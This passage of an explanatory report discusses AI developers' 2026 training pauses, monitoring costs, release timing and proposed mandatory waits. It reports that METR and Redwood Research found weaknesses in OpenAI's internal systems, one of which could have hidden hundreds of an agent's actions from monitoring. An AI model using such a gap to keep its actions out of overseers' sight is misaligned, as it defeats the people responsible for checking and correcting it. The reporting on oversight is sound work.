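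Outsiders have also struggled to check the repairs. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when its next training run was due to start or when it will start. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its filing to investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

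The costs are uncertain. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. This could be a lasting burden under a cap. If a developer used half its allowance to run agents and had to monitor all of them, monitoring would take another 10% of the allowance unless the regulator exempted it.

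The pauses had little visible effect on products. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after restarting its largest training run. That release is weak evidence of the pause's effect, because the run was for later versions of Astra, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic released new models in September and November. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Progress might have been faster without the pauses, but delaying part of a company's training by a few weeks evidently doesn't outweigh a trend that strong.

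A mandatory year-long freeze would be much harder on a developer than a voluntary one, since the developer couldn't end it when it became uncomfortable. Anthropic's proposals suggest how much competition limits voluntary restraint. Its 14-day wait before a new frontier model may work on successors is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that, according to Tech Trenches, it wants Congress to require of every frontier developer.
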